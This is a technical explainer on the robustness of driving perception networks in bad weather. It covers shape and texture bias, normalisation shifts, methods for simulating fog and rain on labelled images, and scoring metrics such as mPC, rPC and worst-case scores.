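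They then replaced the textures in the training photographs with those of randomly chosen paintings. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape 81 per cent of the time. They also trained a network on both the original and the repainted images and tested it on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, each at five severities. The benchmark's mean corruption error measures a network's errors relative to those of AlexNet, an older network that scores 100. Adding the repainted images to the training set lowered this error from 76.7 to 69.3. The error for snow fell from 77.8 to 68.0, but the error for fog fell only from 66.1 to 64.7, so texture seems to matter less in fog.

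The repainted images also gave the network more varied training data, which might explain the improvement even if its use of shape had not changed. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the two effects by training on outline drawings, which contain shape but no texture. On 400 images with conflicting shape and texture, the network trained with outlines chose the shape 155 times, compared with 144 times for the network trained with repainted images and 63 for the one trained on ordinary photographs. But training on outlines did not consistently improve robustness. Mixing photographs with repainted outlines gave the greatest robustness, yet strongly reduced the preference for shape. This is good evidence that the variety of styles caused the improvement, though the experiments used only 20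 classes and a small CNN.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, also dispute the original finding. They point out that the conflicting images had texture all over the background, and that people answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes. In their own test, they removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They either smoothed away texture or cut the image into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid destroys the overall shape, while a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up local shapes such as a wheel or an ear. They showed the same 800 images to 20 people and a range of networks.

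| Share of accuracy kept | Overall shape broken | Local shape broken | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (modern CNN) | 95% | 65% | 93% |
| ViT (transformer) | 93% | 64% | 92% |
| Swin (transformer) | 92% | 71% | 91% |
| CLIP (transformer trained on images with captions) | 96% | 76% | 95% |

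By this measure, the older CNN relied mainly on local shape. Burgert and colleagues did not test weather, but their result is consistent with how fog and rain affect edges. Fog lowers contrast, which erases small pieces of outline, and rain streaks break them up, while the overall layout of the scene remains.

### Normalisation settings from clear weather

A CNN usually rescales its features between layers. The most common method, batch normalisation, replaces each value z with (z − μ)/σ, where μ is a mean and σ is a standard deviation. During training, the network calculates μ and σ from the current batch of images. After training, it uses fixed values from the training set, so a network trained in clear weather applies clear-weather values to a foggy image.

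Suppose a feature has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20 in clear weather, and fog halves every value, so the mean becomes 25 and the standard deviation 10. Rescaling with the clear-weather mean and standard deviation then gives an average of −1.25 instead of 0. If the values follow a bell curve and the network sets negative ones to zero, fewer than 1 per cent of positions stay active, compared with half in clear weather. Rescaling with the mean and standard deviation of the foggy images would restore the feature exactly.

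In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) tested this correction on ImageNet-C, recalculating μ and σ from the damaged images without labels or retraining. ResNet-50's mean corruption error fell from 76.7 to 62.2, and 25 standard networks all improved, typically by about 10 points. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) reports a similar benefit from the same kind of correction.

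In tests by Schneider and colleagues, correcting the shifted means and variances recovered about a third of the accuracy that ResNet-50 loses on damaged images. The network classifies 76 per cent of clean images correctly but only 39 per cent of damaged ones, which rises to 51 per cent after the correction. The correction also recovers about a third of the loss on the benchmark's weather group (snow, frost, fog and changed brightness), where it lowers the error rate from 54 to 44 per cent. Schneider and colleagues conclude that the shifts explain most of the loss on damaged images, but these figures support a weaker claim.

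Real fog also limits the correction because nearby objects keep almost all their contrast while distant ones lose most of it. Batch normalisation applies the same μ and σ across the whole image, so the correction can't strengthen the features of a distant car without also changing those of a nearby one.

The correction also needs enough suitable images. The error was 65.0 with eight images. With one image, it was 71.4 when the old settings kept most of the weight and 118 when the old and new settings had equal weight. The correction made almost no difference when the researchers mixed different kinds of damage. A car in steady fog meets the same conditions for many frames, but consecutive frames show much the same scene, so the new settings could reflect a tunnel or a line of trucks instead of the weather.

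### Transformers and large pretrained networks

A transformer divides an image into patches and combines information across all of them, so it can use distant parts of the image from its first layers. In the table of shape and texture results, transformers rely on local shape much less than the older ResNet-50. However, ViT relies on it about as much as a ResNet-50 with modern training, so training explains much of the difference. Yin and colleagues did their frequency experiments before vision transformers were in use, so their numbers may not apply to transformers.

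The normalisation explanation doesn't apply directly to most vision transformers, because they calculate μ and σ from each image. Doing so isn't enough to make a network robust. Schneider and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, which also uses each image's own values, and its mean corruption error was 72.4. The ordinary version's error was only slightly higher, at 76.7, and fell to 62.2 after correction.

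Training on far more images had a larger effect. A CNN pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images had an error of 51.7 on ImageNet-C, compared with 66.6 for the same design trained on ImageNet alone. Recalculating the Instagram-pretrained network's normalisation settings lowered its error by only 0.1 points and slightly raised the error of a larger version.

The broadest comparison for driving tasks is *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), which covers 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors. It ranks each model by its worst score across many kinds of artificial image damage. Models with transformer backbones did better in both tasks, although one modern CNN, ConvNeXt-B, came close in detection. Model size had only a moderate effect. All the detectors had very low worst-case scores because they failed almost completely on a few effects, including fog that thickens with distance. The comparison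 doesn't cover backbones released in 2026, so it can't show whether the newest ones still have this weakness.

### Why the size of the pixel change predicts little

In a test on PASCAL VOC photographs, the amount by which damage changed an image's pixels was a poor guide to how much it harmed a detector. For each kind of damage, Michaelis and colleagues compared the share of clean AP that Faster R-CNN kept with the root-mean-square error (RMSE), a measure of the typical change per pixel. The correlation was positive, at 0.45. Contrary to expectation, the detector tended to keep more of its score when the pixels changed more.

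Structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, had a correlation of 0.48 with performance, this time in the expected direction. Each measure accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in performance. If each of the 15 kinds of damage counts as one data point, either correlation could be due to chance. Both measures are therefore poor guides to performance, and the results don't show that larger changes are safer.

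In an invented example, half the pixels in an image have a brightness of 60 and the other half 120. A uniform haze with transmission t = 0.7 and airlight A = 210 changes these values to 105 and 147. The RMSE is 37, but each edge stays in place and keeps 70 per cent of its strength.

Turning 2 per cent of the original image's pixels black or white at random gives an RMSE of only about 19. However, ResNet-50's first filters cover 7 × 7 pixels, so 63 per cent of filter positions contain at least one false pixel. A white pixel on a dark surface differs from its neighbours by 195, over three times as much as the real edge, so the network receives strong false signals across most of the image.

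Rain streaks and snowflakes resemble this noise in that they change few pixels but change them sharply. Haze is fairly harmless only while it is thin and uniform. In fog that thickens with distance, the most faded parts of the image can include the vehicles a detector needs to find.

### Missed, false, misclassified and misplaced objects

AP and classification accuracy don't show which kind of mistake a network makes. The links in this table are therefore inferred from how weather changes the image and how networks process it, not from counts of errors in each condition.

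| Error | Weather most likely to cause it | How it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | Fog, spray, heavy snowfall, a drop on the lens | Edges fade or disappear, and the confidence score falls below the threshold |
| False object | Wet roads, rain at night, drops on the lens | Reflections and bright drops produce patterns that resemble vehicles or lights |
| Wrong class | Moderate fog, snow lying on objects or the road | The general outline remains, but the details that separate similar classes are gone |
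| Wrong position or distance | Spray, lying snow, drops on the lens | Part of the object is hidden, or the drop bends the view |

Fog is more likely to cause missed objects than false detections because it removes detail from the image and adds little. Rain can cause both errors in the same image. A segmentation network must assign a class to every pixel, so when it misses an object, it gives the object's pixels the wrong class. For example, it may label a pedestrian in fog as road or building.

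The usual scoring rules make these differences even harder to see. If a detector labels a van as a car, the evaluator counts a false car and a missed van. A box placed too far from the object also counts as a false detection and a miss. A rise in both counts may therefore mean the detector is still finding objects but labelling or placing them badly.

Some distance errors don't affect the detection score. On a flat road, a network can estimate a car's distance from the point where its wheels touch the ground. With a camera 1.5 metres above the road and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, that point is 30 pixels below the horizon for a car 50 metres away. If spray hides the lowest 5 pixels of the car, it appears to be 60 metres away. For a car 1.5 metres tall, the shortened box still has an IoU of 0.83 with the true one, so it counts as correct at the usual 0.5 threshold.

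## How artificial weather is added to test images

To measure how much fog, rain or snow a network tolerates, engineers need labelled images of the same scene in clear and bad weather, and a measurement of how intense the weather is. They can rarely get such images in real weather, because light and traffic change along with the weather. Halder and colleagues noted in 2019 that no dataset combined object labels with systematically recorded rainfall rates. For many tests, engineers therefore add artificial weather by computer to clear-weather images that already have labels, then score the network against those labels.

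The original labels stay valid only if the edit doesn't move, hide or add objects. Suppose an edit deletes 3 of the 100 cars in a test set and adds 3 new ones. Measured against the original labels, a flawless detector would have a precision and recall of 0.97, and the loss would look like an effect of the weather. Methods differ in this risk and in the information engineers need before they can start.

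### Filters that need only the image

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard fog, snow and frost filters as part of ImageNet-C, a benchmark of damaged photographs. Michaelis and colleagues adapted the filters to images of any size and applied them to Cityscapes. Both teams ask researchers not to train on the filters, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a network handles damage that was absent from its training data.

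The fog filter begins with a random cloud texture from the diamond-square algorithm. The algorithm starts with widely spaced points, gives each point midway between them the average of its neighbours plus a random amount, then repeats this with half the spacing and a smaller random amount. This produces a texture p with values from 0 to 1. According to the code, which the software package YAMLE includes in an adapted copy, the filter adds the texture to the photograph and rescales the sum. For a photograph J whose brightest value is 1, the result is

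I = (J + c·p)/(1 + c)

where c rises from 1.5 at the mildest severity to 3 at the strongest. Writing t for 1/(1 + c) turns this into I = J·t + p(1 − t), which is the fog equation with two changes. The transmission t is the same at every pixel, and a random texture replaces the even brightness of the airlight. The code takes no depth as input, so the filter does ignore distance.

| Severity | c | Contrast left at every distance | Distance at which real fog with 150 m visibility leaves as much |
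|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 40% | 46 m |
| 2 | 2 | 33% | 55 m |
| 3 | 2.5 | 29% | 63 m |
| 4 | 2.5 | 29% | 63 m |
| 5 | 3 | 25% | 69 m |

In real fog with a visibility of 150 metres, a car 5 metres ahead keeps 90 per cent of its contrast and one 200 metres away keeps 2 per cent. The mildest version of the filter leaves both with 40 per cent, so it removes too much contrast from near objects and too little from distant ones. The filter also darkens the scene where the texture is close to 0, whereas daytime fog makes dark objects brighter. Severities 3 and 4 differ only in how fine-grained the texture is, so the severity number doesn't measure fog density.

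For snow, the code fills a layer with random noise, enlarges it, keeps only the brightest specks and smears them in a direction within 45 degrees of vertical. It then blends the photograph with a bleached copy, which makes up 45 per cent of the mix at the highest severity, and adds the snow layer twice, the second time upside down. Distant objects get flakes of the same size as near ones, and no snow settles on the road.

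The frost filter blends part of a photograph of ice crystals into the test image. It ignores the distance to the scene, but this is not a problem because ice on a windscreen is equally close to the camera everywhere. The frost has little variety, since the code picks from only the first five of the six pictures it lists.

Rain is not among the 15 standard types of image corruption. The closest is an extra filter called spatter, which adds pale turquoise blobs to the image at the three mildest severity levels and brown blobs, meant to look like mud, at the two most severe.

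These weather filters don't move anything in the photograph, so the original bounding boxes still fit. At worst, a snowflake or a patch of ice completely covers a small object.

### Fog from a depth map

Fog that thickens with distance requires a depth map, which records the distance to the scene at each pixel. In *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022) added depth to the standard filters, arguing that uniform effects are unlikely in the real world. They compute fog with the fog equation. For photographs without depth measurements, they estimate depth with a neural network called MiDaS, so the method works on almost any dataset. Where a simple filter for the same effect exists, they set their five severity levels to match the average structural similarity (SSIM) between that filter's images and the clean ones, so the levels don't correspond to fixed visibilities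 either.

*Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* introduced Foggy Cityscapes, which uses fixed visibilities. The dataset comes in five versions, with β from 0.005 to 0.06 per metre. Michaelis and colleagues got their detector scores for thickening fog from the three lightest versions, with β = 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02.

Most of the work in making Foggy Cityscapes went into repairing the depth map. Cityscapes was filmed with two cameras side by side, and software estimates depth from how far each point shifts between the left and right images. These estimates have large holes and many errors. The repair method discarded depth values where the matched points differed in colour, then divided each image into about 2,000 small patches and fitted a flat plane to the depths in each one. A patch with too few valid depths was given the plane of a nearby patch of similar colour. The next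 steps were to convert depth to distance, calculate the transmission and smooth it without blurring it across edges in the photograph. The airlight's brightness was estimated from the photograph.

They also had to reject most of the 3,475 finely labelled photographs. Cityscapes contains many sunny scenes, and fog looks wrong over sharp shadows. The makers kept only the 550 overcast scenes in which the software had taken its airlight value from the sky. They added fog to another 20,000 images without this selection, accepting lower quality to get more images.

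### How depth errors become fog errors

Distance is hard to estimate from a pair of cameras when the object is far away. For two hypothetical cameras 20 centimetres apart, each with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, an object 100 metres away shifts by only 4 pixels between the two images. A one-pixel error in that shift changes the estimated distance to 80 or 133 metres. With β = 0.02, the simulated fog then leaves the object with 20 or 7 per cent of its contrast instead of the correct 14 per cent. If every distance is overestimated by 20 per cent, the effect is the same as raising β by 20 per cent, so the test fog is thicker than labelled.

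Holes in the depth data cause more obvious faults. If software fills a hole on a car 30 metres away with the depth of a building 100 metres away, the simulated fog leaves that part of the car with 14 per cent of its contrast and the rest with 55 per cent. The artificial edge between the two parts could cause errors in a network that real fog would not.

A depth map may also record a different distance from the one used in the fog equation. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) points out that datasets such as Cityscapes usually give the distance straight ahead from the camera's image plane, while fog acts along the direct line from the camera to the object. For an object 45 degrees to the side, that line is 41 per cent longer than the depth. At a depth of 50 metres and β = 0.02, using depth by mistake leaves 37 per cent of the contrast instead of 24 per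 cent. Foggy Cityscapes converts depth to the direct distance.

Because the smoothing step follows edges in the photograph, it can let colour patterns on a flat surface leak into the fog. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019) reduces this leakage and keeps the outlines of objects sharper by using Cityscapes' hand-drawn labels to decide where the depth should change. This probably makes the fog more accurate, but it also builds the correct outlines into the test image, which might make segmentation slightly easier.

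There is some evidence that a better depth map improves a network's performance. In the Foggy Cityscapes study, a segmentation network was given extra training on each of three versions of the images and tested on 101 real foggy photographs. It reached 37.8 per cent mIoU with the full method, 36.8 without the final smoothing and 36.2 when each hole was filled from the nearest valid pixel, compared with 34.9 without any training on fog. The three versions came out in the same order under a second training schedule, although all of them then scored below 34.9. The differences are small for a set of 101 images, and because they come from changing the training images, they don't show how much a poor depth map changes a test result.

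Depth-based fog doesn't move objects, so boxes and pixel labels still line up, but it can erase an object from the image. Ordinary images store brightness in 256 steps. With β = 0.06, an object that differs from its background by 100 steps in clear air differs by less than half a step beyond 88 metres. It disappears when the software rounds the values, but its box remains in the labels. Counting a miss is reasonable when testing whether the car can see what is ahead, because the object would still be on the road, but less reasonable when judging the network, since no network could find the object in that image.

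### The rain procedure step by step

Rain needs more inputs than fog because nearby drops are visible individually. Halder and colleagues start from a clear image, its depth map, the camera's settings and a chosen rainfall rate, and proceed as follows:

1. Depth. They estimate depth from images and lidar for KITTI and from single images for Cityscapes, then adjust the depth map so that its edges match those in the photograph. They consider this alignment more important than exact distances.
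2. Attenuation. They fade the scene according to the rain formula and add a veil of scattered daylight to represent the distant drops.
3. Drop simulation. A particle simulator calculates the position and motion of every drop at least 1 millimetre across. It takes account of the camera's exposure time and the car's speed, which comes from GPS where available and is otherwise random.
4. Streak selection. For each drop, they choose the closest match in size from Garg and Nayar's database of 20 rain streaks, each in 10 versions that show how the drop wobbles as it falls. They stretch and turn the streak to fit the simulated path.
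5. Lighting. They estimate the light around the car from the photograph. Each drop's brightness is 94 per cent of the average light within its 165-degree view plus 6 per cent of the average from all directions.
6. Blending. They blur the streak to match the camera's focus and blend it into the faded image according to how long the drop covers each pixel during the exposure.
7. Exposure. They rescale the finished image so that its average brightness equals that of the original, as a camera's automatic exposure would.

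The last step restores the brightness but doesn't add the side effects of automatic exposure. The lighting step is also approximate, because a drop refracts light from outside the photograph. Halder and colleagues acknowledge they may misjudge the brightness when the picture shows very little sky or a lot of it.

Thirty-five people rated 30 images on a five-point scale for how realistic the rain looked. On a scale from 0 to 1, real photographs averaged 0.78, images made with the procedure 0.57, and images from three datasets made for research on rain removal 0.41, 0.31 and 0.12. The procedure therefore scored 0.16 above the best of those datasets but 0.21 below real photographs. These ratings measure what people think rain looks like, and a network may be sensitive to details that people overlook.

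Halder and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure leaves out wet surfaces and splashes. It also omits drops on the lens or windscreen, so the test covers only streaks and fading. However, engineers can set the rainfall in millimetres per hour and repeat the test exactly, and all the labelled objects stay in place.

In *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) add some of the missing ground effects to KITTI images, using estimated depth and masks for each type of surface. They keep KITTI's original vehicle labels.

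### Simulated and reconstructed scenes

A driving simulator draws the whole scene from a three-dimensional model, so it provides the exact distance at every pixel and depth doesn't have to be estimated. It also tracks the position of every vehicle, so it can render the same traffic in clear air and in several densities of fog. In FogDrive, for example, Panwar and colleagues applied the fog equation to the exact depth from CARLA, an open-source simulator.

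Labels from a simulator can still be incomplete. FogDrive has boxes only for vehicles that return at least five points to a simulated lidar. Panwar and colleagues checked 8,096 images against CARLA's own pixel labels and found that the boxes covered at least 99 per cent of vehicles within about 40 metres, but only 88 per cent overall. If a detector finds a distant unlabelled vehicle in clear weather, the detection counts as a false positive. Fog hides the vehicle and removes the false positive, so precision can rise even though the detector has not improved.

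A simulator's main drawback is that the entire image is artificial. A network trained on photographs may make unusual errors even in simulated clear weather, and its response to simulated fog may differ from its response to fog over a real street. Comparing each foggy score with the clear score from the same simulator reduces this uncertainty but can't remove it.

Other methods build a three-dimensional model of a real street from photographs, then add weather to the model, so the fog and snow are consistent from every viewpoint. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *MeteoVerse* that these methods require views from several positions and a resource-intensive reconstruction of each scene. The images also deteriorate when the simulated car leaves the original route, because the cameras never recorded the view from there.

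### Image-to-image networks

An image-to-image network learns to add weather from examples instead of using a formula. The most common type is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network edits clear photographs and a second is trained to distinguish the results from real photographs of rain. The first learns to produce images that the second can't distinguish from real ones. The clear and rainy photographs don't need to show the same places, which is useful because matched pairs are scarce.

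This method can reproduce wet roads, dark skies and reflections that nobody has written equations for. But the second network checks only whether the picture resembles the rainy photographs. If those contain more lit headlights and fewer pedestrians than the clear ones, the first network can improve its score by adding headlights and removing pedestrians. Some versions also require another network to be able to turn the rainy image back into the original, which discourages large changes but doesn't guarantee that every small object survives.

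Halder and colleagues give two other reasons for not using GANs to measure robustness: nothing ensures that the images obey the physics of weather, and the amount of rain is hard to control. Testers can use GAN images to check whether a network fails in something that looks like rain, but they can't easily find the rainfall rate at which it starts to fail.

### Diffusion models that edit driving video

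A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until a picture or video emerges. To keep the result close to an existing scene, engineers guide each step with information from the original video. In *AutoAWG*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) of the carmaker Xiaomi describe such a system, designed so that edited videos could keep their original labels.

In their experiments, a detailed line drawing of the original image preserved objects well, but it also preserved the texture of tree bark and other surfaces that snow or rain should change. A depth map allowed much stronger weather but captured little of an object's detail. The system therefore uses detailed line drawings only for vehicles, people, traffic lights and signs. It uses a rougher sketch for everything except the sky, and a depth map for the whole image. Errors on the important objects also count for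 more during training.

These controls preserve a car's outline but not necessarily everything inside it. An edit could turn on a brake light or change the text of a sign without moving a bounding box. Such changes don't affect a test that only counts vehicles, but they could affect a test of the whole driving system.

Intensity is another weak point. Hu and colleagues choose the type of weather, then check whether CLIP, a network that matches images to text, classifies each frame as that type. This doesn't measure how heavy the rain is. *Controllable Weather Synthesis and Removal with Video Diffusion Models* (2025) offers finer control over six effects. It defines their strengths with quantities from Unreal Engine, a program for rendering 3D scenes, such as fog density, the share of the ground under puddles and the height of the snow cover, and rescales each one from 0 to 1. A higher setting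 means a stronger effect, but a value of 0.5 can't be converted to millimetres per hour or metres of visibility without the original scale. Even with that scale, someone would have to measure whether the finished video matches the setting.

NVIDIA offers a general tool of this kind called Cosmos Transfer. NVIDIA's *Physical AI at NeurIPS 2025* describes how the tool changes the weather and lighting in driving videos, guided by depth, edges and segmentation. NVIDIA says a later version, Cosmos Transfer 2.5, works from simulations and other 3D inputs. The company has announced that the CARLA simulator will include the tool, and it expects developers to vary the weather in a simulated scene with a short text instruction. Combining the two is attractive for testing because the simulator supplies exact labels and the diffusion model makes the images look more realistic. The labels stay exact only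 if the diffusion model preserves the simulator's geometry.

### World models that generate the whole scene

A world model generates future video in response to the camera's movement or the car's actions, instead of editing existing video. MeteoVerse, released in September 2026, needs only one image, a description of the scene, the desired weather and a camera path. Wu and colleagues trained it on more than 50,000 clips of real rain, snow and fog. Users can set the intensity of each type of weather from 0 to 1.

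Those numbers come from judgements about appearance. A vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, assigned each training clip a severity level and then a value within it. A second AI model checked the results. Fog at 0.5 is therefore fog that a particular model rated about half as severe as the worst, and it doesn't correspond to a fixed β or visibility. The paired sunny videos are artificial too, because real recordings of the same moment in sun and rain don't exist.

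For a perception test, the larger problem is that the labels on the starting image don't cover the frames the model generates after it. If the model adds a cyclist who appears from behind a van two seconds later, no existing box marks the cyclist. Someone must label the new frames, or another network must do it and add its own errors.

In February 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo introduced a world model, based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that generates matching camera and lidar data (Waymo, 2026). Engineers can change the weather and time of day with text, specify the car's actions, and set the road layout, traffic lights and behaviour of other road users. The examples include light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge and a snow-covered street lined with palm trees, which would be almost impossible to film. Because engineers choose where to place other road users, the layout can in principle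 provide labels. However, Waymo gives no figures for how accurately the images follow the layout, and words such as "foggy" or "snowy" don't specify the amount of fog or snow in physical units.

*Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025) adapts NVIDIA's general video models to driving and uses them to produce synthetic data for training perception and driving networks, especially on rare situations. A later general model, Cosmos 3, handles text, images, video, sound and actions in one system, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia bets big on physical AI at GTC Taipei*. Better training results would show that generated images are useful, but wouldn't be enough to justify using them in a test set, where a wrong label directly changes the score instead of being one training error among many.

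### Checking that the old labels still fit

Filters and physical models don't redraw the objects in an image, so engineers can largely trust them to leave those objects intact. They have to inspect the output of generative models, which may alter or remove objects. FID, the usual measure of picture quality, is little help here because it compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, which hardly change when one pedestrian disappears.

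Hu and colleagues ran a detector on edited nuScenes frames and scored it against the original bounding boxes. Its mAP was 0.355 on the raw frames, 0.338 on the edited ones and 0.182 on frames from MagicDrive-V2, an earlier generator. This is good evidence that their system preserves objects far better than MagicDrive-V2 does. On the rainy frames alone, the score fell more, from 0.344 to 0.293.

A detector's score can't fully show whether the labelled objects are still intact after weather is added, because realistic bad weather should lower the score even when every label is correct. A large drop might come from heavy rain or from deleted cars, while a small one might mean that the objects are intact or that the rain is too faint to matter. The average score can also barely change when a person has vanished from a few frames.

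Regenerating each video in its original weather would separate these causes better, since any loss would then come from the editing. Hu and colleagues did this to measure picture quality. To check the videos with edited weather, people can compare a sample of frames with the originals and record every object that has moved, vanished or appeared. The sample should include many small and distant objects, because a generator can lose these most easily and fog affects them most.

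The following table compares the methods. The entries on realism are rough judgements, except for the scores from the rain study.

| Method | Inputs | Control over intensity | Realism | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple filter | One image | Five levels without physical units | Low | Fog is equally thick at every distance |
| Depth-based fog | Image and depth map | β, and so visibility in metres | Good for even daytime fog | Depth errors give objects the wrong amount of fog |
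| Physics-based rain | Image, depth map, camera settings | Rainfall in mm/h | 0.57, against 0.78 for real photographs | Roads stay dry |
| Driving simulator | 3D model of the scene | Exact if the weather model uses physical units | Depends on the simulator | The scene itself looks artificial |
| Image-to-image network | Clear and bad-weather photographs for training | Weak | Often convincing | Objects appear or vanish |
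| Diffusion editing | Video with depth, outlines or masks | Type of weather, or a scale from 0 to 1 | High | Small details change, or the weather is too weak |
| World model | Image or road layout, text, camera path or driving actions | Text, or a scale from 0 to 1 | High | New objects have no reliable labels |

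## Scoring a network across levels of fog and rain

Engineers can measure how a network's errors grow as the weather gets worse by adding artificial weather to labelled images. They run the network on the same scenes each time and change only the kind or strength of the weather. Researchers usually condense the results into one or two averages, which make networks easy to compare but don't show how a network performs in any particular weather.

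### The standard test and its two scores

Robustness tests for detectors commonly follow the procedure that Michaelis and colleagues published in 2019:

1. Train the network on ordinary images, then freeze it so that nothing in it changes during the test.
2. Measure its AP on the clean test images.
3. Apply one corruption, such as fog, to every test image at the lowest severity, and measure AP again.
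4. Do the same for all 15 corruptions at all five severities, which gives 75 scores.
5. Average the 75 scores.

The average is the mean performance under corruption:

mPC = (1/N_c) · Σ_c [(1/N_s) · Σ_s P(c,s)]

P(c,s) is the score with corruption c at severity s, N_c is the number of corruptions (15) and N_s the number of severities (5). Dividing by the clean score gives the relative performance under corruption:

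rPC = mPC / P_clean

Segmentation tests can use the same formulas with mIoU in place of AP. Before the final test, developers can check a method on four extra corruptions, including speckle noise and spatter.

The two scores can rank networks differently, as these invented figures show:

| | Clean AP | mPC | rPC | AP lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 40 | 20 | 50% | 20 |
| Network B | 30 | 18 | 60% | 12 |

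A is ahead on mPC and B on rPC. On these numbers at least, A is the better choice for a car because it finds objects better in both clean and damaged images. rPC measures how much of its clean score a network keeps when images are damaged. It is a poor guide for choosing between networks because a low clean score can raise it. For example, a detector with an AP of 5 in all conditions would have an rPC of 100 per cent.

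This happens with real networks too. Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on COCO photographs, on copies repainted in the styles of artworks, and on both together. The version trained only on repainted copies had the highest rPC (66 per cent) and the lowest mPC (14.1). Training on both gave an rPC of 59 per cent and the best mPC, 20.4. Michaelis and colleagues rank networks by mPC but ask people to report all three numbers, which seems right.

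rPC can also rise when a network loses just as much AP as before. The larger backbones that raised Faster R-CNN's clean score on COCO left its loss under corruption at about 18 points. Since rPC equals 1 minus the loss divided by the clean score, it went up from 50 to 57 per cent. The larger networks were better in general, but the damage cost them no less.

### Cityscapes-C and Foggy Cityscapes

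Cityscapes-C applies the 15 corruptions at five severity levels to the 500 validation images of Cityscapes, producing 37,500 corrupted images. In the original 2019 results, Faster R-CNN fell from 36.4 AP on clean images to an mPC of 12.2, which is an rPC of 33 per cent. Mask R-CNN, a related detector, fell from 37.5 to 11.7. These results are for detectors of that time and are useful mainly as a historical baseline.

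The Cityscapes-C average of 12.2 mostly reflects corruptions other than weather. Only three of the 15 are weather effects (snow, frost and fog), and none is rain. Most of the others are kinds of noise, blur and digital damage, such as heavy image compression. On Foggy Cityscapes, the same detector's AP fell from 30.2 at a visibility of 600 metres to 18.7 at 150 metres, which is still more than 6 points above the Cityscapes-C average.

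The foggy scores are also more useful to an engineer because each one corresponds to a known visibility. If a system needed an AP of 25, this detector would be good enough down to a visibility of about 300 metres, where it scored 25.1. At visibilities of 600, 300 and 150 metres, an object 35 metres away would keep 84, 70 and 50 per cent of its contrast, and the share of its clean AP that the detector kept was within 2 percentage points of those figures. This match makes the results easier to remember, but it rests on three points from one detector, probably depends on how far away the objects in Cityscapes are, and may not hold in thicker fog.

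### Twelve networks in measured rain and fog

Halder and colleagues also used physical units, and they covered rain as well as fog. They tested six detectors on 7,480 KITTI images and six segmentation networks on 2,995 Cityscapes images. Each network faced 15 weather settings:

- clear weather
- rain at 1, 5, 17, 25, 50, 100 and 200 mm/h
- fog with a visibility of 750, 375, 150, 75, 50, 40 and 30 metres

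In rain of 200 mm/h, every detector lost at least 12 per cent of its clear-weather score, and three of the six lost 25 to 30 per cent. Faster R-CNN and DSOD held up best. Most detectors could still find large objects that faced the camera.

Segmentation scores fell much more. Every network lost at least 30 per cent in heavy fog and almost 60 per cent in strong rain. ESPNet, a small network designed for speed, was among the top three of the six in clear weather, but it lost 85 per cent in rain of 200 mm/h and came last.

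Fading alone can't explain why segmentation did worse in rain than in fog. Rain of 200 mm/h leaves a visibility of about 280 metres, while the thickest fog in the test left only 30 metres. Halder and colleagues suggest that the streaks caused the difference, which is consistent with streaks creating false edges in a network's first layers. They also note that the rain had little visible effect on some images that the networks segmented badly.

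Part of the gap between detection and segmentation may come from how the images were made and how the networks were trained, rather than from the tasks themselves. The simulated rain assumed an exposure of 2 milliseconds for KITTI and 5 milliseconds for Cityscapes, so the Cityscapes streaks were longer for a given speed. The depth maps also came from different methods, and the networks had different training data. The largest losses, at 200 mm/h, do not represent ordinary rain, because bursts that heavy are usually brief.

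The detectors' scores fell roughly in a straight line as fog thickened, whereas Halder and colleagues call the effect of rain "chaotic". In fog, engineers can therefore test at a few visibilities and estimate the scores in between. Rain requires more tests because a streak may cross a distant pedestrian in one image and miss the same pedestrian in another. To tell a real weakness from bad luck, engineers need closely spaced rainfall rates and several random arrangements of drops at each rate.

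### Newer detection and segmentation networks

All 12 of those networks date from 2019 or earlier. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, the large 2025 comparison of segmentation models and detectors, shows that newer designs score considerably higher on clean images, but that scores on damaged images have risen more slowly. InternImage, a modern CNN, was among the most robust backbones for segmentation and still lost a significant share of its score. Several recent detectors, including DINO and DDQ-DETR, did relatively well with a large transformer backbone and very poorly with the older ResNet-50.

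Each network's worst-case score is its lowest mIoU or AP across all corruptions at one severity:

GAM_s = min over c of P(c,s)

GAM stands for "generalization ability measure". The published results use severity 3 only. For segmentation, the minimum is taken over the 15 standard corruptions. For detection, it also includes eight effects from the depth-based set. The detectors' near-total failures occurred under three of these eight effects, the fog and two kinds of motion blur.

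That failure in fog is a warning, but it can't be converted into a visibility distance, because severity 3 has no value in metres. Faster R-CNN kept half its AP on Foggy Cityscapes at 150 metres' visibility. The newer test may have used much thicker fog, or its everyday photographs from COCO may have been harder.

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* also reports that detectors with a high average on the 15 standard corruptions tend to have a high average on the depth-based ones. It therefore recommends the standard set, which takes fewer resources to run, for most comparisons, except where researchers want to study failures under specific corruptions such as depth-based fog or motion blur. That exception is especially important for driving, because a team that tested only with the standard fog filter could miss a near-total failure in fog that behaves more like real fog.

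### Multi-camera 3D detection

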